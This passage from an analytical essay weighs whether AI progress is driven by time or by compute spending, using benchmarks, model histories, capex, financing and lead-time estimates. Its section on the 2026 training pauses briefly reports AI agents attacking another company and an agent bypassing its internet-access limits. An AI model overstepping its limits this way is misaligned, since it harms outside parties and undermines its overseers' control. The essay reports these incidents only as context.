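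On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on similar tasks. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend might not show up. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up as much.

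These results count against the simplest calendar forecast, which assumes a constant rate of progress. A straight line drawn through ECI scores in early 2024 would have predicted about half the progress that followed. A calendar forecast could instead use a curve that bends upwards, but the curve that fit best depends on a change in the kind of model, which could not have been predicted from the date alone.

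The study can't show whether spending caused the acceleration, because none of the eight curves includes a term for compute. "Reasoning" also refers to several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Growth in training compute for the best models slowed during the acceleration, so the acceleration does not support the spending view. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Their compute grew less than 1.6-fold a year, while the largest training runs of any kind grew fivefold.

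If better methods triple efficiency every year regardless of spending, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year at the old rate and less than 5-fold at the new one. On a logarithmic scale, the pace of progress should have fallen by over 40%, but it nearly doubled.

OpenAI tried both approaches within six months. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a much larger model trained in the traditional way. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates that it had ten times the compute of GPT-4. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump, and that no single cluster of computers was big enough for it. (Tenfold is far below the 190-fold implied by the estimate that Mertens and colleagues used, which is another reason to doubt that estimate.)

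GPT-4.5 disappointed most people. It did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much to use, and within two months of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw it. Many commentators concluded that extra compute had stopped improving models.

To check this, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Their scores show how performance rises with compute when methods hardly change. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as that trend predicted for its estimated compute, so on this evidence scaling worked as well as before. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Meta refine their models differently after pre-training, and one reader pointed out that outsiders can't test the unrefined versions.

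Figures from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* help explain both GPT-4.5's good result and its bad reception. In that paper, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. Two years of better methods at the frontier should have added another 0.6. GPT-4.5 therefore gained roughly what its compute would predict, but very little of what new methods had added to the other models users compared it with.

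GPT-5 came out in August 2025, scored higher still, and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to changes in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new reasoning methods then let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves the performance that used to require $200 million and $2 million. The figures are rough and vary by benchmark.

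OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and training problems than it had, and it faced pressure from competitors to release something. It was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of GPT-4 and the usual increase between generations, would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You expected no pre-training run of that size before 2027.

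### Did other spending speed up?

GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's compute budget grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that progress continues when budgets fall.

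Spending can explain an acceleration, though, only if it grew faster than before, and the available figures make that doubtful. OpenAI's R&D budget grew 1.8-fold. Allowing for cheaper computing, its R&D compute grew perhaps 2.7- to 3.6-fold, depending on how quickly it got the newest chips, which is slower than the fivefold growth in the largest training runs. The OpenAI figures are projections from press reports and cover only one company and one year.

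Sales of AI chips are a better defence of the spending explanation, but they don't fit recent scores. Sales grew sixfold in 2023, before the acceleration, and could explain faster progress in 2024 because it takes months to install chips and train models on them. But sales have since grown only about 2.5-fold a year, so if progress followed chip sales, it should have slowed again by now. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, the same rate as before.

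The part of the budget for post-training on reasoning did grow faster. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing this compute tenfold every four months. It started from about 1% of the total, so they could do this without spending much more overall. The compute that models use to answer questions also rose.

Spending on training compute alone was a poor predictor of progress over these years. Spending that also includes research, reinforcement learning and longer answers can fit the facts, but only if one kind of compute suddenly became much more productive than the others. A forecaster could not have predicted when that would happen from the date or the size of the budget. Research spending probably made it happen sooner, but we can't tell by how much.

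The broader version predicts that progress should slow when post-training compute can no longer grow tenfold every four months, unless total compute grows faster. That pace can't last once post-training takes up a large share of the total, and in September 2025 Epoch AI thought it could continue for little more than a year. A year later, the ECI shows no slowdown. Developers may have returned to larger training runs, as Epoch AI expected, or methods may have kept improving. Estimates of the compute used to train the 2026 models would help distinguish between these explanations.

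### Developers with less compute

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. This is close to an experiment, because the reason for the restrictions was national security, not slow progress in Chinese laboratories. If capability depends on compute, the restrictions should leave Chinese developers further behind than they would otherwise be. The calendar view is mainly about the frontier, but it gives no reason to expect a chip shortage to widen the gap.

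The gap has stayed fairly small. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. People often cite such figures as evidence that compute matters less than its buyers think.

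A short lag is less of a problem for the spending view than it seems. In the accounts that Denain and Wu compiled, OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, over slightly different periods. Suppose that followers can use the same methods as the leaders, and that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from methods). Then

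lag in years = log(compute disadvantage) / log(15)

The frontier moves so fast that a 23- to 35-fold disadvantage in compute puts a developer only 1.2 to 1.3 years behind.

The remaining difference could easily come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies that are behind can also read published research and skip the experiments that failed. Some Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or use chips they bought before the rules tightened, so it is uncertain how large their disadvantage really is.

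Distillation also makes the lag a poor guide to what would happen if spending stopped everywhere. A follower that learns from frontier models can stay a constant distance behind them as long as someone else pays to improve them. If the leaders stopped spending, their followers would catch up and then have no stronger models to learn from. A cleaner test would need a developer with few chips and no access to stronger models, and it is hard to think of one.

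### Developers with more compute

Some companies have spent heavily on training without clearly overtaking their competitors. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4, but Epoch AI notes that it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. xAI spent around $500 million on training Grok 4, but Transformer reports that testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had relied on brute force, without the improvements in method that its competitors were paying for.

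These cases show that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. They are much weaker evidence about whether compute helps, because Meta and xAI might have done worse still with smaller runs, and we remember these models because they disappointed people. In the regressions, too, developers differ widely in what they get from the same compute. Forecasters should be careful about which training runs they count, since the largest runs grew fivefold a year but often didn't produce the best models.

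### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers chose to pause some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Both followed an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

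Unlike the AI winters, these pauses weren't caused by poor progress, which makes them better evidence in that respect, but they were far too short for any effect on progress to be measurable. At 15 ECI points a year, two weeks with no progress would mean a loss of 0.6 points. The top three models in Epoch AI's September ranking scored 166, 164 and 162, so a loss that small would be invisible. On METR's measure, the time horizon doubles every four months, so two weeks of progress would lengthen it by about 8%, which is well within the margin of error for a single model.

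Even those figures are too high, because only part of the work stopped. The companies kept their chips and staff and could move them to other projects, and competitors kept working. Any effect would also be delayed. For example, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after the August hold ended, and the model took first place in the ECI, but OpenAI had already been testing it before the pause.

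By 7 October 2026, OpenAI's second pause had lasted less than two weeks according to public information, and it was too early for any measure of capability to show its effects. OpenAI had said only that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. If every leading developer paused for three months, capability would end up about 4 ECI points lower than it would have been otherwise, a difference that might be just large enough to detect. Even then, such a pause would test the effect of halting training more than the effect of halting spending, because builders would keep finishing data centres and developers would restart with more compute than they had when they stopped.

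| Episode | Calendar view predicts | Spending view predicts | What happened | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat compute per AI program, 1960 to 1990 | Steady progress | Very slow progress | A stall outside chess and a few rich projects, by Moravec's account | Nobody measured progress in most fields |
| Funding cuts of the 1970s | No effect | Slower progress | Elite laboratories lost money while the field grew | Poor results caused some of the cuts |
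| Expert-systems boom of the 1980s | No effect | Faster progress | Disappointing results | Most of the money paid for hand-written rules |
| AI winter of the 1990s | Steady progress | Slower progress | Speech and handwriting recognition became products | Cheaper chips gave each program far more compute |
| Faster growth in compute after 2010 | No effect | Faster progress | Neural networks took over the field | No capability measure covers the break, and data grew too |
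| Trend since 2024 | Constant rate | Faster progress only if inputs grow faster | Faster progress on three of four measures | Reasoning methods made one kind of compute far more productive |
| GPT-4.5 | Two years of normal progress | A gain from ten times the compute | About the gain that compute alone would give | Its compute is an estimate |
| GPT-5 | Continued progress | A weaker model than GPT-4.5, if only training compute counts | A stronger model | R&D compute rose |
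| Chip restrictions on China | No wider gap | A lag of a little over a year | Small open models a year or less behind | Distillation from stronger models |
| Training pauses of 2026 | No effect | A loss of less than 1 ECI point | No measurable effect yet | Too short, and only some training stopped |

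## How long can spending on compute keep growing?

Unlike a trend that depends only on the date, a trend driven by spending can't continue indefinitely, because the money has to come from an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. Anyone who forecasts progress from spending therefore also needs to estimate how long budgets can keep growing faster than the economy.

### Spending as a share of the economy

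Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, largely in data centres and the chips inside them. After their first-quarter results for 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. That is a rise of 77%. Another three years at the same rate would give

$725 billion × 1.77³ ≈ $4.0 trillion in 2029

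Four companies would be investing $4 trillion, the equivalent of 3.4% of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025 according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It is also about 13% of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. If the growth continued, the four companies would spend more than today's American output in 2033 and more than today's world output in 2035.

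The sum is rough. It counts some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other companies that build data centres. But correcting it would move the dates by only a year or two. The time left before spending reaches some ceiling is

years left = ln(ceiling / current share) / ln(growth of spending / growth of the economy)

The four companies' current share is about 0.6% of world output. The table assumes that the world economy grows by 5% a year in money terms:

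| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2029 | Years from 2026 to reach 5% of world output | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $4.0 trillion | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 60% | $3.0 trillion | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 37% | $1.9 trillion | 7.9 | 10.5 |

Nobody knows the limit on compute spending, but at 77% annual growth its exact level hardly matters, since doubling that limit would extend the trend by only 1.3 years. Slower growth would extend the trend by much more.

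Forecasts for 2027 imply slower growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion as of late October. He thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, an increase of about 37%, because the companies have told investors to expect large increases. The research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese, to rise by 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

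New entrants could make up some of the difference. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is in neither group of companies. It plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

### Revenue and borrowing

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Fitzgerald reports that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital investment, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

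Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and shareholders. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The four companies' combined market value fell by $900 billion when they published their third-quarter results. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

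AI developers have much less money of their own than the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published in August, examines how Anthropic paid for its expansion. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. The largest part, $34.5 billion, works like this:

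1. Investors lend to a new company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which helps to make them, covers most of any remaining loss.

Broadcom's guarantee covers $30 billion of the debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The guaranteed lenders also get their money back first, which explains some of the gap. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites and has a similar guarantee from Google.

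Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because investors lent so much to a company with so little revenue. The next large deal supports this only in part, because lenders were still willing to provide the money but wanted better terms. In late October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for more Broadcom chips for Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some banks nearly withdrew as interest rates rose. Broadcom's chief executive persuaded them to stay by offering higher interest and wider guarantees. Broadcom can't keep adding guarantees forever, and the credit rating agency Moody's warned that several such deals in a short period would increase Broadcom's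 risk.

Anthropic's documents for its stock market listing show that its spending commitments far exceed its annual revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November the company had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic will owe the money even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time.

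Anthropic can pay for its compute for now. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November, its stock market listing and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders. Demand was strong enough for the shares to sell above the planned price range.

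The private sale is weaker evidence of investors' confidence because its $26 billion came from Broadcom, Nvidia, Alphabet and other companies that profit when Anthropic buys compute. If AI revenue disappointed, these companies would lose orders at the same time as their shares lost value, and they might also lose money on guarantees.

### Power, memory and chips

The supply of equipment also limits spending. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because of late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Buyers have already booked almost all the memory that manufacturers will make for AI systems in 2027 and 2028, according to a Moody's report summarised in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

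Shortages like this make spending a poor guide to compute. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that higher component costs account for some of the spending growth TrendForce expects. If budgets rise by 60% while equipment prices rise by 20%, companies get only 33% more equipment. A forecaster who looked only at budgets would think the amount of equipment was growing almost twice as fast as it was.

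In some places, electricity is the slowest of these inputs to expand. A new grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to the same Moody's report, so some American developers plan to generate their own power. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reform could shorten the wait but could also make data centres pay more of the cost. Local opposition to data centres is also growing, and Key4biz interprets the American midterm elections as a vote for stricter regulation and more local involvement in new projects.

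The leading developers have avoided some of these limits by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI notes that most of it still goes to other users, so Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their compute faster than the total has grown. Once they used most of the supply, their compute would grow only as fast as the industry could produce chips and connect data centres. Epoch AI thinks they could reach that point within a few years.

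### Why larger clusters take longer to build

Epoch AI also argues that compute growth will slow well before investors reach any limit on what they will spend, because each increase in scale takes longer to build. One reason it gives is that investors won't pay for an enormous expansion all at once. An investor who overestimated the returns and built a cluster (a group of linked chips) a thousand times larger than today's would lose about a thousand times as much. A cautious investor would expand tenfold, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to expand again.

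The second part is that the wait gets longer. Small developers can rent chips within days, while the largest projects require new power plants and chip factories:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Time before use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
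| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Chip factories take so long to get running partly because their equipment is slow to arrive. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto chips. The chipmaker then has to install them and learn to produce chips with few defects.

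From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute at the time of the estimate, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, but the delay is about five years because the extra time applies to every step along the way. At 2.2-fold growth, the expansion takes a little over five yearly steps. By the last step, the lead time is 1.8 years longer than at the start, so the extra wait averages about 0.9 years per step and adds up to nearly five years.

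The result is sensitive to the estimate of one year per tenfold increase. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI gives eight months and says four is plausible. By the same arithmetic, the eight-month figure would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about three years, and the four-month figure would delay it by less than two.

The main weakness is the assumption that investors wait for the results of one step before they pay for the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that better tests of economic usefulness might let investors judge a model sooner, and Anthropic's recent contracts suggest that some don't wait at all. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and has signed contracts that run until 2045. If developers start several expansions at once, longer lead times delay the first delivery but don't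 necessarily slow growth after that.

Investors still limit their risk in other ways. In the $34.5 billion deal that Epoch AI studied, lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. This protects them if deliveries stop, but they have committed to the whole amount before seeing what the chips earn.

Builders can also work faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes up to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and governments could speed up construction. Epoch AI doubts that such measures will prevent a slowdown, and it is probably right about chip factories and power plants, which depend on equipment that only a few companies make. But there was not yet a slowdown in the four cloud companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026, which was 84% higher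 than a year earlier.

### Earlier warnings

People have predicted before that AI developers would soon be unable to afford more compute. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months, or almost 11-fold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* argued against being confident that this growth would stop soon. The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away.

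In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) responded that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. *On AI and Compute* summarises his reasoning. The compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in experiments, so most of the growth came from companies spending more. Even companies as large as Google and Amazon couldn't sustain that for long.

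In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) reached the same conclusion with data up to 2020. They thought the slowdown might already have begun, partly because training had become so expensive.

*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, estimates that the model cost $5 million to $12 million to train. If that cost had doubled every 3.5 months, a single training run would have cost more than the world's annual economic output by 2027. Cheaper chips would have postponed this by only a year or so.

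Compute growth slowed. Staying on the 2018 trend would already have required an experiment with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, and nobody had run one. The training compute of frontier language models has since grown about fivefold a year, which is about two thirds of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the old growth rate couldn't last, but developers could still spend much more. Capital spending by TrendForce's nine cloud providers will reach about $957 billion in 2026, close to the $1 trillion that OpenAI gave in 2018 as the world's hardware budget. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since capital spending includes buildings. In 2018, few investors would have put this much money into AI, because it earned so little. The limit on spending rose when customers began to pay for the models.

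### Can AI raise its own ceiling?

If better AI brings in more revenue, developers can spend it on more compute, which makes the AI better still. On this argument, today's budgets are a poor guide to future spending, because AI will increase what companies can afford. If AI made the whole economy grow faster, even the comparison with world output would be too pessimistic.

Recent revenue supports the first part of this argument. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. (Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share, so the total is somewhat inflated.) PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies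 in summer 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than its spending on compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic took in $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the next quarter, compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to Observer, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72. Anthropic pays for new chips before they bring in revenue, so one bad quarter may not mean much.

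However, revenue is also a share of a finite economy. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, in about six years leading AI developers would earn as much as the whole world economy produces. They don't treat this as a serious forecast. Either growth slows before then, or AI changes the economy so much that today's output is no longer a useful comparison. A company can also raise its revenue by replacing something customers already buy, which lets it spend more without making the world richer.

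Two explanations have been suggested for the surge in 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough to win a large new market, as ChatGPT did earlier, in which case growth should slow as that market fills up. Or each improvement in capability may open another market, so growth could continue as long as the models improve.

In the second case, slower progress would also slow the growth of spending. Fewer new markets would open, revenue would grow more slowly, and developers would have less to spend on compute. Sales of existing models would reduce the effect for a while, because many potential customers haven't adopted them yet. But developers have signed compute contracts on the assumption that their revenue will grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about one and a half times its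 annualised revenue in the third quarter. If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic couldn't pay for all the compute it has ordered.

### What a flat budget would still buy

If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which is 1.49-fold a year at the recent rate estimated by Epoch AI. A tenfold increase would then take 5.8 years, compared with 1.4 years at the fivefold annual growth of recent training runs. Given the margin of error in the hardware price estimate, it could take between 4.5 and 7.5 years.

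The slowdown would take a few years to set in, because new chips add to those that companies already own. Suppose capital spending has been growing by 77% a year and performance per dollar by 49%, so that the compute companies buy has grown about 2.6-fold a year. Spending then goes flat. The table counts the compute they buy in the last year of growth as 1, and ignores chips that wear out:

| Years after spending goes flat | Compute companies buy that year | Total compute they own | Growth of the total |
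|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 1.6-fold |

The total still nearly doubles in the first year, although the budget hasn't grown. Most of that growth comes from the size of recent budgets, so the rising number of chips in use isn't evidence that compute no longer depends on spending.

If spending stopped growing, hardware might also improve more slowly, because flat orders would give chipmakers less reason to invest in new designs and factories. For a year or two, though, prices might fall faster than usual, because sellers with unsold chips would have to accept lower profits and the current shortage of memory would ease.

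A developer on a flat budget could also move compute from customers to research, but only once. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers, it would have given up $16.3 billion of revenue and raised its research compute to at most 1.5 times the actual level, about the gain that cheaper hardware provides in a year.

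## What would a slowdown in compute growth do to progress?

On a flat budget, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. To forecast capability from that, we need a rule that connects the two. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple one, in which METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale, so half of fivefold growth a year is about 2.2-fold growth a year, because two years at that rate multiply compute by about five.

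### Deriving the rule

The derivation has five steps:

1. The horizon Y depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute.
2. It follows that growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
3. Research raises A, and the only research input is the compute used for experiments, E. In the long run, the idea-production equation then gives growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
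4. If developers always divide R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, g. So growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
5. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and R&D compute each grew at a steady rate. With λ/β fixed, γ must have been constant too.

If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. The paper's estimates are 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiple is about 0.89. The horizon then doubles each time R&D compute grows about 2.2-fold. If training compute grew but experiment compute didn't, doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the training compute.

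The forecast itself doesn't use these estimates. It needs only the ratio of the two past trends:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

As with Sahal's algebra for Wright's law, this ratio includes the effects of anything else that grew steadily over the same years. The derivation gives a reason to think compute was the cause, but it leaves out time by assumption, since neither its first step nor its third includes the date.

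### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share the same methods should fall on a straight line when we plot log horizon against log training compute. A family with better algorithms should have a higher line, but with the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. That gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels.

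The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so its largest model had less text per parameter than the smaller ones. To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to work out the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. Plotting that instead raised the R² to 0.949.

They don't consider this test decisive, since it covers only two families and the lines may still bend. They add that it can't distinguish their model from others in which γ is constant. This matters a great deal for choosing between time and spending, because the test holds algorithms fixed. It supports the first two steps of the derivation but can't show what makes algorithms improve. A model in which A rises with the date would predict the same parallel lines.

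The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, that growth requires effective compute to have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves 3.5-fold for algorithms, close to the estimates from regressions. Unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, this one includes improvements made after pre-training, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

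### The forecast from OpenAI's budget

Whitfill and colleagues estimated past compute growth by piecing together OpenAI's R&D spending from 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, then converting the dollars to FLOP. For future growth, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that performance per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute after 2030 would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

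On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the old trend would have it.

The delay is longer for 80% horizons because their milestone was further away. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend put at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one that it put at the start of 2031 arrives three years late. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, they reach any given length at least a year later, and all of that extra progress happens during the slow period.

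For practical use, the delay at high reliability matters more than the delay at 50%. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If the rule is right, a slowdown would delay dependable AI by more than the delay forecast for the 50% horizon.

The dates deserve less confidence than this pattern because they come from one company's plans at one moment, and the researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that compute, investment, data and energy can probably all keep growing exponentially until 2030, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests an earlier slowdown.

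### From 16 hours to a month

A smaller example shows how much depends on the rule. Start from a horizon of 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away

At one doubling every four months, that takes about 13.5 months. If compute growth halves and horizon growth slows in proportion, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

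The table compares this with two other assumptions. The last column shows the case where budgets stay flat, so compute grows about a quarter as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| What drives the horizon | Compute growth as before | Compute growth halves | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date alone | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| The date and compute, equally | 13.5 months | 18 months | 22 months |
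| Compute alone | 13.5 months | 27 months | 55 months |

The proportional rule probably exaggerates the delay over periods this short, because it holds only after research has adjusted to the slower growth. Suppose training and experimental compute have both been tripling every year, λ/β is 1, and growth then halves. Growth in training compute slows at once, but algorithmic progress slows only gradually. The month-long horizon arrives after about 22 months if λ is 1 and about 19 if λ is 0.2, which is hardly longer than when half of progress comes from time.

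### Researchers, diminishing returns and the split of compute

To test its assumptions, the paper includes a variant in which human researchers supply about two thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and reaching the month-long horizon in the example takes 25 months instead of 27. The difference is small because compute still contributes to both training and experiments. If the company slowed its hiring in step with its compute, the original rule would hold exactly. Such a slowdown in hiring seems likely when money is the cause, since the same investors pay for staff and compute.

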